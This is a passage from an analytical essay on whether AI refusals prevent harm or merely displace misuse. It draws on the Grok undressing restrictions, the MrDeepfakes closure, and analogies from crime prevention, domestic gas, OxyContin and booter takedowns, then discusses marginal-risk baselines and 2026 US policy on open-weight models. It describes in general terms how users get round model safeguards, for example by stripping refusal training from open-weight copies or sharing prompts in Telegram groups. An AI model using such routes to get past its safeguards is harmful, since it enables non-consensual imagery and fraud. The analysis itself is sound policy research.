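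The nearest substitute for Grok on X was Grok's own website. CIR found that after the 9 January restriction, people could still make undressing images there without logging in, and AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people on 20 January. Neither organisation counted the images made there before and after the restrictions, so an unknown share of the apparent fall on X may have been people switching to private use.

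Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another possible destination, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others for sexual images. In posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos. Stable Diffusion models produced about 42% of the images, and Wan produced 66.5% of the videos.

The 4chan board can't have replaced much of Grok's output. Its users posted about 590 fake images and videos a day, while CCDH's estimate for Grok comes to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Even if former Grok users had made everything on the board, it would have equalled only about 0.2% of Grok's earlier output. The share of the harm could be larger, because the 4chan material was more explicit. Many people may also have made images at home or with a Telegram bot without posting them.

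Cui and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions. An earlier study of the same board implies about 10,000 posts a week in the year to September 2025, and theirs implies about 13,700. But the later data has fewer discussion threads per week, the two teams collected posts differently, and the board was already growing in 2025. The increase in posts is therefore weak evidence that Grok's users moved there.

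Some committed users had never relied on Grok alone. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* describes an AI Forensics analysis of 2.8 million messages from Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. Undressing bots were among the services members wanted most, but members also shared prompts for Grok and Gemini. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that so many public requests would ruin Grok for fakes and wanted people to use private groups instead.

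### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes began in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and became one of the largest sites for sharing and commissioning sexual deepfakes. It closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

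Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied 4chan and two sites they call A and B. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened to the deepfake forum on each site without the closure and the new law. Suppose that before May, adding 60% of the weekly post count in one ordinary pornography forum to 40% of the count in another closely matched the count in the deepfake forum. Applying the same percentages after May gives an estimate of how many posts the deepfake forum would otherwise have had. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual number of posts and this estimate.

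They then ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each ordinary forum as if the closure had affected it. If the deepfake forum differs from its estimate more than any other forum does, the difference is less likely to be due to chance. The p-value depends on that ranking, so with ten forums it can't be lower than 0.10.

| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap after the closure | p-value |
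|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The first five gaps were the largest in their placebo tests, while the last two could easily be due to chance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read 1,000 thread-opening posts on the 4chan board and found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. They conclude that the closure and the law mainly moved activity to other sites, with no sign of an overall slowdown.

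The timing is less clear than this conclusion suggests. Activity on site A started to diverge in mid-March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis back to that deadline, the increase remained, but they could not tell which event had caused it. A separate incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April.

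Better AI tools could also explain part of the increase. The comparison forums mostly contain ordinary pornography, so they reflect changes in general interest but not sudden progress in AI. Open video generators improved quickly in 2025. If they led people to post more deepfakes everywhere, the analysis would attribute that growth to the closure and the law.

The size of the increase also suggests that displacement was not the only cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The statistically significant increases on sites A and B total 840 posts a week, more than six times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average near the end, and posts on different sites may not be comparable. Still, its former users would have had to become much more active to account for the whole increase.

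The study is good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse when a major site closed, but the closure may still have prevented some. Activity might have grown even faster if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not follow individual members to other sites, so they can't say how many stopped.

Displacement can also change who gets hurt. MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrity targets, but Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fake images and videos on the 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities. Someone who moved from MrDeepfakes to the board could start making fakes of a classmate or colleague, so the harm could rise even if the number of images stayed the same.

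### Casual users and committed communities

Sexualised images on X fell quickly after the restrictions on Grok, while deepfake activity elsewhere kept growing after MrDeepfakes closed. The most likely explanation is that the users were different. Many Grok users seem to have joined a public trend on a site they already used. MrDeepfakes members had spent time learning the tools and finding people who shared their interest, so they had more reason to look for a new site. The Stable Diffusion hobbyists were similar, but they could keep using the old model, so they didn't have to move.

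In the formula for harm prevented, a large share of casual users would give up, while for committed users r and s would add up to close to 1. This fits all three cases, but individual users weren't tracked in any of them. Some people who stopped posting Grok images may have started using a private tool regularly.

Committed users also make abuse easier for casual ones. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of producers on 4chan fulfilled requests and helped newcomers learn. The most active producer made 780 items. People who request images from this group need no model or technical skill, and neither do customers of the paid forum services that sell fake nudes.

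Telegram bots are similarly simple, and many offer free credits to new users. Jarvis found bots with consecutive numbers in their names, a sign that operators replace each one after Telegram removes it. Some operators keep a permanent website that directs users to the latest bot. Of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues surveyed, two companies offered online access to 3,930, so customers don't need powerful computers. If tools like these become as easy to find and use as Grok was on X, refusals by any one model will stop fewer casual users.

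The Grok case mainly supports the argument for safe defaults in open-weight models, since it suggests that many people who use a popular app may not look for another tool when it refuses. Kamachee and colleagues respond similarly to the claim that safeguards are useless once unsafe models exist, arguing that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. But X could change Grok for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on each company that uses it to keep the refusals in place.

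Researchers could learn more from the next such episode if they started collecting data before it happened. Many Telegram bots display how many monthly users they have. A daily record of those numbers would show whether they rise when a popular chatbot starts refusing to undress people in photos.

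## Displacement in crime, public health and drug policy

Criminologists, epidemiologists and economists have spent decades testing the objection that locks, police patrols and drug controls only move a problem elsewhere. Their best studies count the total harm before and after an obstacle appeared, including harm that people did by other means. Research on AI misuse mostly lacks such counts.

### Crime around a protected target

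Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. Better locks and street closures are typical examples, and refusal training would also fit. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, with 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the protected targets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

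Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute the spread of crime reduction beyond an intervention's targets to offenders' mistakes. They don't know how far the added risk extends, and they overestimate how much less worthwhile the crime has become. Someone refused by one AI model might similarly assume that every model would refuse.

The 26% is the share of checks that found displaced crime. A check that found five displaced burglaries counts as much as one that found 500, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of s, the share of blocked misusers who switch to a substitute. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the amount of displaced crime with the reduction at the protected site, and the displaced amount tended to be smaller.

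The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the checks by what the offender might change:

| What changes | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was as common as displacement overall only because of the checks for effects in other places. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Only 49 checks covered changes of method, which is the kind of change a misuser makes by switching AI models.

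### Using a buffer area to calculate the net effect

To find out whether crime has moved, evaluators often count it in a protected area, in a buffer area around it and in a similar control area further away. Suppose that a town fits better locks in one neighbourhood and counts burglaries for a year before and a year after:

| Area | Before | After | Expected without the locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
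| Protected | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Buffer | 100 | 105 | 90 | +15 |
| Control | 400 | 360 | | |

Burglary fell by 10% in the control area, so without the locks it would probably have fallen by 10% in the other two areas. The locks prevented 60 burglaries in the protected area, but 15 of these moved to the buffer area, so the net reduction was 45. An evaluator who ignored the buffer area would conclude that the locks prevented 33% of burglaries (60 of 180) instead of 25% (45 of 180).

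The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* describes the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime in the buffer area with the change in the protected area. Here, 15 of the 60 prevented burglaries moved to the buffer area, so the quotient is −15/60, or −0.25. A positive quotient would indicate diffusion.

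In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues used the same three areas to study policing concentrated on small places, such as patrols of crime hot spots. They found 44 evaluations and could pool 16. For the protected and buffer areas, they calculated an odds ratio, which is crime before divided by crime after, divided by the same figure for the control area. A ratio above 1 means that crime fell by more than in the control area. In the burglary example, the ratio is 1.5 for the protected area and 0.86 for the buffer.

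Some evaluations reported several results, so Bowers and colleagues calculated one average from the most favourable results and another from the least favourable. The protected areas averaged 1.39 and 1.15, and the buffer areas 1.14 and 1.04. The last figure is not significantly different from 1, but neither average for the buffer areas suggests that crime moved there. This is fairly weak evidence of cause and effect, because only five of the 16 evaluations assigned areas at random.

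*Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* reports virtually no displacement of crime around the sites of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, diffusion of benefit appeared in 23% of 383 buffer zones and displacement in 2%.

These results depend heavily on geography. Offenders know some streets better than others, and offending in an unfamiliar place takes more effort and carries more risk, so displacement becomes less likely with distance. Software users face no such distance, and a copy of a model with its refusal training removed may be on the same website as the original. To measure displacement from an AI model, a study would need a buffer area that included every tool the model's users could reach, and a control group of users whom the change didn't affect.

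Buffer areas can also miss displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. People who misuse AI can make both of these moves without travelling.

### Domestic gas and suicide in Britain

In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to British homes was toxic and accounted for about two in five suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced it with a far less toxic kind. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, gives suicide rates from before and after the change. The decreases below are per 100,000 people.

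| Population | Fall in gas suicides | Fall in all suicides | Share of the first fall that other suicides offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 8.65 | 8.00 | 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 77% |

The overall suicide rate fell by a third in England and Wales but by only 10% in Scotland. The last column would measure displacement if nothing else had affected suicide, but unemployment rose in England and Wales during the period, and researchers could not determine its effect. The 8% may also be too low, because another analysis in the review found that suicides by other methods rose by 28%.

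Other events can easily hide an effect, as in Northern Ireland. Gas suicides almost disappeared there, and the overall suicide rate fell until 1973. But by 1988, after years of civil disorder, the overall rate was well above its 1964 level.

England and Wales had an unusually good result by international standards. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports on 13 countries that made domestic gas less toxic. Gas suicides fell in every country where researchers could calculate a rate, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13, fell in two and did not change in three.

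*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* describes a review of 62 evaluations, from 26 countries, of restrictions on all kinds of poison. The median fall in poisoning suicides was 1.18 per 100,000, while the median fall in the overall suicide rate was 0.09. But the change in the overall rate varied widely between evaluations, and the middle half ranged from a fall of more than 2 to a rise of more than 1.5. Variation that large could easily hide a real fall of about 1.

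Restricting one means can therefore lower total harm even when others remain, though it doesn't always. The British case gives some reason to think refusals can prevent harm when someone is in a short crisis or a moment of anger, because an obstacle may be enough to stop a person whose intention would soon pass.

The comparison with gas is weaker for open-weight models. Gas suppliers changed the product for every household they served, and nobody could keep a supply of the old gas. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, though a company that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar. A closer match would be every popular app starting to refuse harmful requests at once.

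### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a slow-release opioid painkiller that many Americans misused. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, which made the most dangerous kinds of misuse difficult. Purdue stopped supplying the old version that August. Like refusal training, the change still let people use the product normally, and determined misusers could get round it with some effort.

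Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths, which had changed little since 1999, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. But the timing alone can't show that reformulating OxyContin in 2010 caused the rise, because governments introduced many other opioid policies around then.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, addressed this by comparing US states, because the new pill should have made the most difference where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths had been almost the same in states with high and low misuse and followed the same trend. They diverged in the year after the change, and the states with the most misuse had the largest increases.

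Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or 155 deaths in a state of 5 million. Nationally, the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The result held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that prescribed opioids too freely. Overall painkiller misuse did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which also suggests that OxyContin was the cause.

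OxyContin misuse fell by 40%, but there was no net change in total overdose deaths, so the prevented fraction for deaths was about zero.

In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) found that over a longer period the reformulation had caused illegal drug markets to grow and evolve, and that deaths from synthetic opioids rose disproportionately in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

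One medical review disputed this explanation, arguing that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010 and that the new pill was therefore not a main cause of the heroin epidemic. Alpert and colleagues reply that a slight earlier rise can't explain such a sharp break in 2010. Alpert also told the American Economic Association that the new pill might stop some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take longer to appear.

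A small survey cited by Alpert and colleagues asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing all drugs. Most of the others presumably continued to take OxyContin in some form. In the formula for harm prevented, s would be 0.33 and the share who gave up would be 0.03. The researchers recruited from treatment programmes, so the respondents probably had more serious addictions than most users. A similar survey of people refused by an AI model could still help to estimate both shares for AI.

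Few people who misuse AI have a motive as strong as addiction, so the OxyContin case is probably too pessimistic a comparison for most of them. But both that case and the closure of MrDeepfakes show that a substitute can be more harmful than the original.

Alpert and colleagues' method would also suit AI. A new model usually reaches most of the world at once, which leaves no control group, but some countries or online communities rely on a given model more than others. If a model's successor refused far more often, researchers could check whether total abuse changed most where people had used the old model most.

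### Takedowns of services that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack sends so much traffic to a website or home internet connection that it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks to people without technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Police have repeatedly seized some of these sites while others stayed open. Researchers can count attacks from all sources, so they can measure how the total changes after a seizure.

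*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, estimated the effects of police action between 2016 and 2019. The study used decoy computers that imitated the machines attackers exploit to record attacks, and a statistical model to predict the expected number each week from the long-term trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), used four sources of attack data to study two later waves of seizures. The last column below multiplies the fall in attacks by its duration, and assumes that attacks would otherwise have been spread evenly over the year.

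| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks prevented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize one leading booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% | Collier and colleagues |
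| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 2.3–4.6% | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | | About 0% | Vu and colleagues |

The figures for December 2022 may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

After the first wave of seizures that Vu and colleagues studied, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned. Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter whose new address was among the million most popular websites three days after the FBI seized the old one. Someone had registered the new address six months earlier and left it unused.

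The replacement sites in Vu and colleagues' study attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, but the total number of attacks recovered within weeks. Customers may have moved to new booters or changed their method of attack. A study of the seized sites alone would have greatly overstated the harm prevented.

Small obstacles had some large effects. Collier and colleagues cite a study which found that after PayPal blocked payments to one booter, only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a different booter.

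Booters are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. The advertisements appeared only in Britain, so the United States could serve as a comparison. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while growth in the United States sped up. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new users from starting. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end.

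Booter takedowns are a good comparison for hosted AI services without refusals, which also need a web address, computers and a way to take payment. They are a poorer comparison for a model that people run at home, because seizing a booter cuts off every customer until it returns, while downloaded copies of a model keep working.

### Conditions that predict displacement

Offenders with a strong motive are the most likely to switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement among addicted, professional or profit-driven offenders than among opportunistic ones. When police and street closures disrupted a London prostitution market, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to earn money. Casual and professional misusers of AI probably differ in the same way.

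Displacement is also more likely when a close substitute exists. Heroin is a close substitute for OxyContin because the two drugs are pharmacologically similar. But after police closed a street marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, none of the dealers turned up at a nearby heroin market. Stricter identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no shift to a range of other crimes. A copy of an AI model with its refusal training removed is a closer substitute for the original than any of the alternatives in these cases.

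People can't switch to a substitute they can't find, however close it is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing doubts that underage drinkers would simply go to another shop when one stops selling to them, because most shops refuse minors and the drinkers may not know which ones don't. The hacking forum in the table closed its booter section without shutting down the booters themselves, but the drop in attacks lasted longer than after any of the seizures. This suggests that search results, download sites and default settings may affect displacement between AI models as much as the strength of the refusals does. The growth of applications built on safety-removed models after a one-command registry matured also fits this explanation.

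People search less when others share what they know. Booters announced their new web addresses on Telegram, so regular customers could follow them. About three-quarters of the IP addresses that visited seized booters visited only one, which suggests that many customers didn't know of several alternatives. With AI models, people can share the model itself as well as directions to it.

These conditions are more useful for predicting who will switch than how many people will. Researchers inferred them partly from theory and partly from cases that differ in many other ways. The conditions also interact. For example, an addict may search for weeks for a substitute that a bored teenager would never look for, but a link in a group chat can remove most of that difference.

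### Substitutes that multiply and improve

Physical limits reduce displacement in some of the older cases. Drug dealers keep rivals off their territory, so outsiders can't easily move in. When police close a large booter, its customers can overwhelm the smaller ones and stop them from working properly (Collier and colleagues). Neither limit applies to a downloaded AI model, and another 10,000 copies don't make anyone's copy slower. Hosted services can run out of capacity, but their operators can rent more computers.

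Criminologists also count delay as a gain, because even motivated offenders commit fewer crimes while they learn new methods. With AI, delay can instead increase harm. Suppose a fraudster who would have made only one attempt asks a model for help in January and is refused, when an unguarded version would have given a 10% chance of success. The fraudster gives up, but tries in July with a new open model that gives a 15% chance. If defences haven't improved, the refusal has raised the expected harm by half. If banks have meanwhile cut the chance to 5%, the refusal has halved it.

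The length of a study therefore matters more for AI than it did for gas, because the alternatives to an AI model can improve every few months and the alternatives to gas did not. A researcher who measured booter attacks only in the month after the December 2022 seizures would have missed the recovery, and the full effect of the new OxyContin pill took years to appear. A three-month study of refusals might record a real fall in harm and end before an open model is released that reverses it.

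## Which baseline to use in release decisions

Any estimate of the harm from releasing an AI model depends on the baseline the evaluator chooses, because the alternatives to the model can improve within months. The choice also affects how much harm the model's refusals seem to prevent.

### One model against five baselines

Suppose someone has removed the refusals from a new open-weight model, and 12% of attempts at a certain fraud would succeed with its help. The table compares that rate with invented success rates for five baselines.

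| Baseline | Success rate | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search today | 4% | +8 points |
| A world without AI | 5% | +7 points |
| Today's closed models, with their safeguards | 9% | +3 points |
| Today's best open models, without refusals | 11% | +1 point |
| The open models of six months from now, without refusals | 14% | −2 points |

Fraud would succeed more often in a world without AI than it does today for a fraudster who uses only web search, because banks would also lose the AI tools they use to detect it.

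For most release decisions, the best baseline is the set of open models that people can already download. Web search is a suitable baseline for misusers who don't know of another model or can't run one. A world without AI is suitable for judging AI as a whole, but not for judging one release, because withholding one model doesn't remove the others. When a new model is compared with existing open models, equal test scores don't guarantee that they are equally useful to a misuser. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* notes that one model may be easier to run or modify, or may make fewer things up.

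The usual definition of marginal risk does not specify which baseline to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that evaluators should compare open models with existing alternatives "such as closed models or other technologies". Two evaluators could both follow this definition and report increases of one point and eight points for the same release.

Evaluators should compare a release with whatever would be available in each month, because the harm it adds can change as better open models arrive. Suppose a release adds 10 frauds a month compared with today's open models, but would add none once better open models arrive in six months. It then adds 60 frauds in total. Comparing the release only with the later models would miss all 60, while applying today's comparison to the whole year would count 120.

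The baseline for refusal training has to be something a blocked user can access. Refusals that nobody could remove would prevent two-thirds of the successful frauds (1 − 4/12) if every blocked user switched to web search, and 8% if they all switched to today's best open models.

### How small increases add up

If evaluators always compare a model with the latest alternatives, each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose AI misuse causes 100 units of harm a year, and developers release any model that raises that total by no more than 5%.

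| Number of releases | Rise caused by the latest release | Harm per year | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 128 | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 163 | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 208 | 108% |
| 20 | 5% | 265 | 165% |

Although every release follows the rule, the harm more than doubles after 15 releases, which would take 15 months at one release a month. A rule that capped total harm at 150 units would allow only eight releases.

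Measurement error can hide a gradual increase in capability. OpenAI reports that some of its test results for gpt-oss had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. If each new model's true score is two points higher than the last, a test that imprecise may show no significant difference at any step, even though ten steps add up to 20 points. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also comparing each new model with one from several years earlier.

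The total doesn't have to rise. If better defences cut the harm by 5% between releases, the total would stay close to 100. Tse and colleagues therefore make the acceptable level of capability depend partly on how well society can withstand and recover from misuse. But someone has to measure whether defences are keeping up, and comparing two models doesn't show that.

### Marginal comparison with a limit beside it

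The main argument for marginal comparison is that blocking a release does no good if misusers can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework to separate the risk that open models add from the risk that existed before. Tse and colleagues likewise hold that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Withholding such a model would still deprive people of benefits that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to open weights, such as being able to adapt models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

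Marginal comparison also helps direct limited testing resources. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones; standard tests for those that match them; and only simplified evaluation for those well below them.

However, these tiers move with the closed frontier. A model that would get the strictest checks today could get the lightest in two years, with the same abilities, because closed models had improved. This would be reasonable only if defences had improved as fast.

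The case for an absolute limit is that small increases in risk add up, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn. OpenAI therefore advises developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI also compared the modified versions of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level in biology and cybersecurity. The modified versions scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, which suggested that they were below that level too. This gave OpenAI a rough check on absolute danger. Comparisons with other open models could do the same only if OpenAI had separately judged how dangerous those models were.

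Even an absolute limit can depend on an unstated baseline. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known threats. If "counterfactual" means compared with the AI models already available, the limit rises with every release. Keeping the limit fixed requires a fixed baseline, such as novices who have only web search.

Tse and colleagues combine marginal comparison with "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes. They also ask developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. They would set capability thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. They don't give a number, and they note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

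An absolute limit can block releases that add nothing to the total. If other developers have already pushed the total in the example to 160, a developer that respects the limit of 150 has to withhold a model that would leave the total unchanged. A sensible compromise is to accept small increases while the total is well below the limit, but only releases that add nothing measurable once it is close to the limit. No single developer is well placed to track the total, so a government body or an industry group would probably have to do it.

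### When someone else will release anyway

Developers often defend a release by arguing that if they don't publish a dangerous capability, someone else will. This is true when an equally capable open model is already available, as was the case for gpt-oss on most biology tests. It is less certain when the argument depends on correctly predicting what a rival will build, when, and whether the rival will publish the weights.

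Withholding an unguarded model can prevent some harm even when a rival will probably release an equivalent. Suppose the model would cause 10 units of harm a month, and there is a 75% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent in eight months. Over two years, withholding the model prevents 80 units of harm in the first eight months. It also has a 25% chance of preventing the remaining 160 units, which adds 40 on average. The expected total is 120 of the 240 units.

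A forecast that a rival will publish its model can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, both will think they predicted correctly, although neither might have published alone. Publishing a model can also help a rival release its own sooner, because the rival can study the weights and build on them.

Without common rules, the least cautious developer decides what becomes available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Developers therefore have to coordinate to guard every model. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, and each independently has a 90% chance of guarding its own effectively. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

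The low odds also weaken each developer's reason to guard its own model. Suppose that guarding a model costs its developer 5 units, that misusers will do 100 units of harm if any of the ten models is unguarded, and that each developer bears a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If each of the other nine developers independently has a 90% chance of guarding its model, the chance that all nine do so is 39%. Guarding the tenth model then prevents 39 units of harm on average but saves its developer only 3.9, less than the cost. If each of the others instead has a 95% chance, the developer's expected saving rises to 6.3 units, more than the cost. Audits or a law could therefore lead a developer to guard its model just by making it more confident that the others will guard theirs.

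Agreement on refusal training alone would achieve less than this example implies. A volunteer who removes the refusal training from one of the ten models and publishes the copy has the same effect as an eleventh developer who releases models without it. Refusal training in all ten models would therefore mainly affect people who don't look for such a copy. Developers would gain more by coordinating on measures that volunteers can't easily undo, such as withholding the weights of the most dangerous models.

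### How company policies and laws use the comparison

Some company policies allow weaker safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

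The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Two companies that followed it could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay above the other's level. But a third company with no such policy could lead both to drop to just above its own level.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, contained a similar provision. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

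Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, a model that offered misusers only what they could already get elsewhere would not reach that level, however dangerous it was.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI restricts the choice of baseline. Özcan and colleagues describe the code as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. It lets companies do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The company has to know the reference model well, and that model must generally have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. A rival's reckless release therefore can't normally serve as the baseline, which removes much of the risk that each such release lowers the standard for the next.

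The EU's rules may also apply to people who modify models. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk takes on the duties of its provider. A company that strips a powerful model's refusals might meet that description, but regulators would struggle to enforce the duties against an anonymous volunteer who did the same.

In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration used marginal risk in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks. That judgment concerned much weaker models than those available in 2026.

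### The dispute over reviewing open models in the United States

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release. Developers could voluntarily give the government early access to assess cybersecurity risks. On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework left out open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

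The exemption soon began to look temporary. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies at the same meeting they were considering adding open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), citing American media, added that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier, according to a WIRED story summarised in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026). But *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check its wording.

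Waiting until open models reach the frontier means using closed models as the baseline. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. For misuse, however, an open model can trail the closed frontier and still be the most capable model that anyone can use without refusals. In the fraud example, the new open model gives fraudsters a 12% chance of success. If the best closed model would give them 15% without its safeguards, the open model would look three points worse. But safeguards limit fraudsters' success with closed models to 9%, so the open model would help them more.

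Companies with different commercial interests took opposing sides. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), which relies largely on American reporting, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia and most of the American technology industry opposed this. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among 25 companies and organisations that signed a letter against restricting open models too early. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued for flexibility and said that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed.

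In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exemption. He accepts that people can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. He cites a demonstration in which a researcher removed a Chinese model's guardrails and asked it how to make a virus that could start a pandemic, and the model answered. But he denies that this makes safeguards pointless. He points out that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs, and nobody concludes that closed models should have none.

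The comparison with closed models is the weakest part of his case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models. A company can refuse to fine-tune its closed model for harmful purposes, and another model trained on the closed model's outputs is usually a weaker imitation. But an open model with its safeguards removed can be as good as the original.

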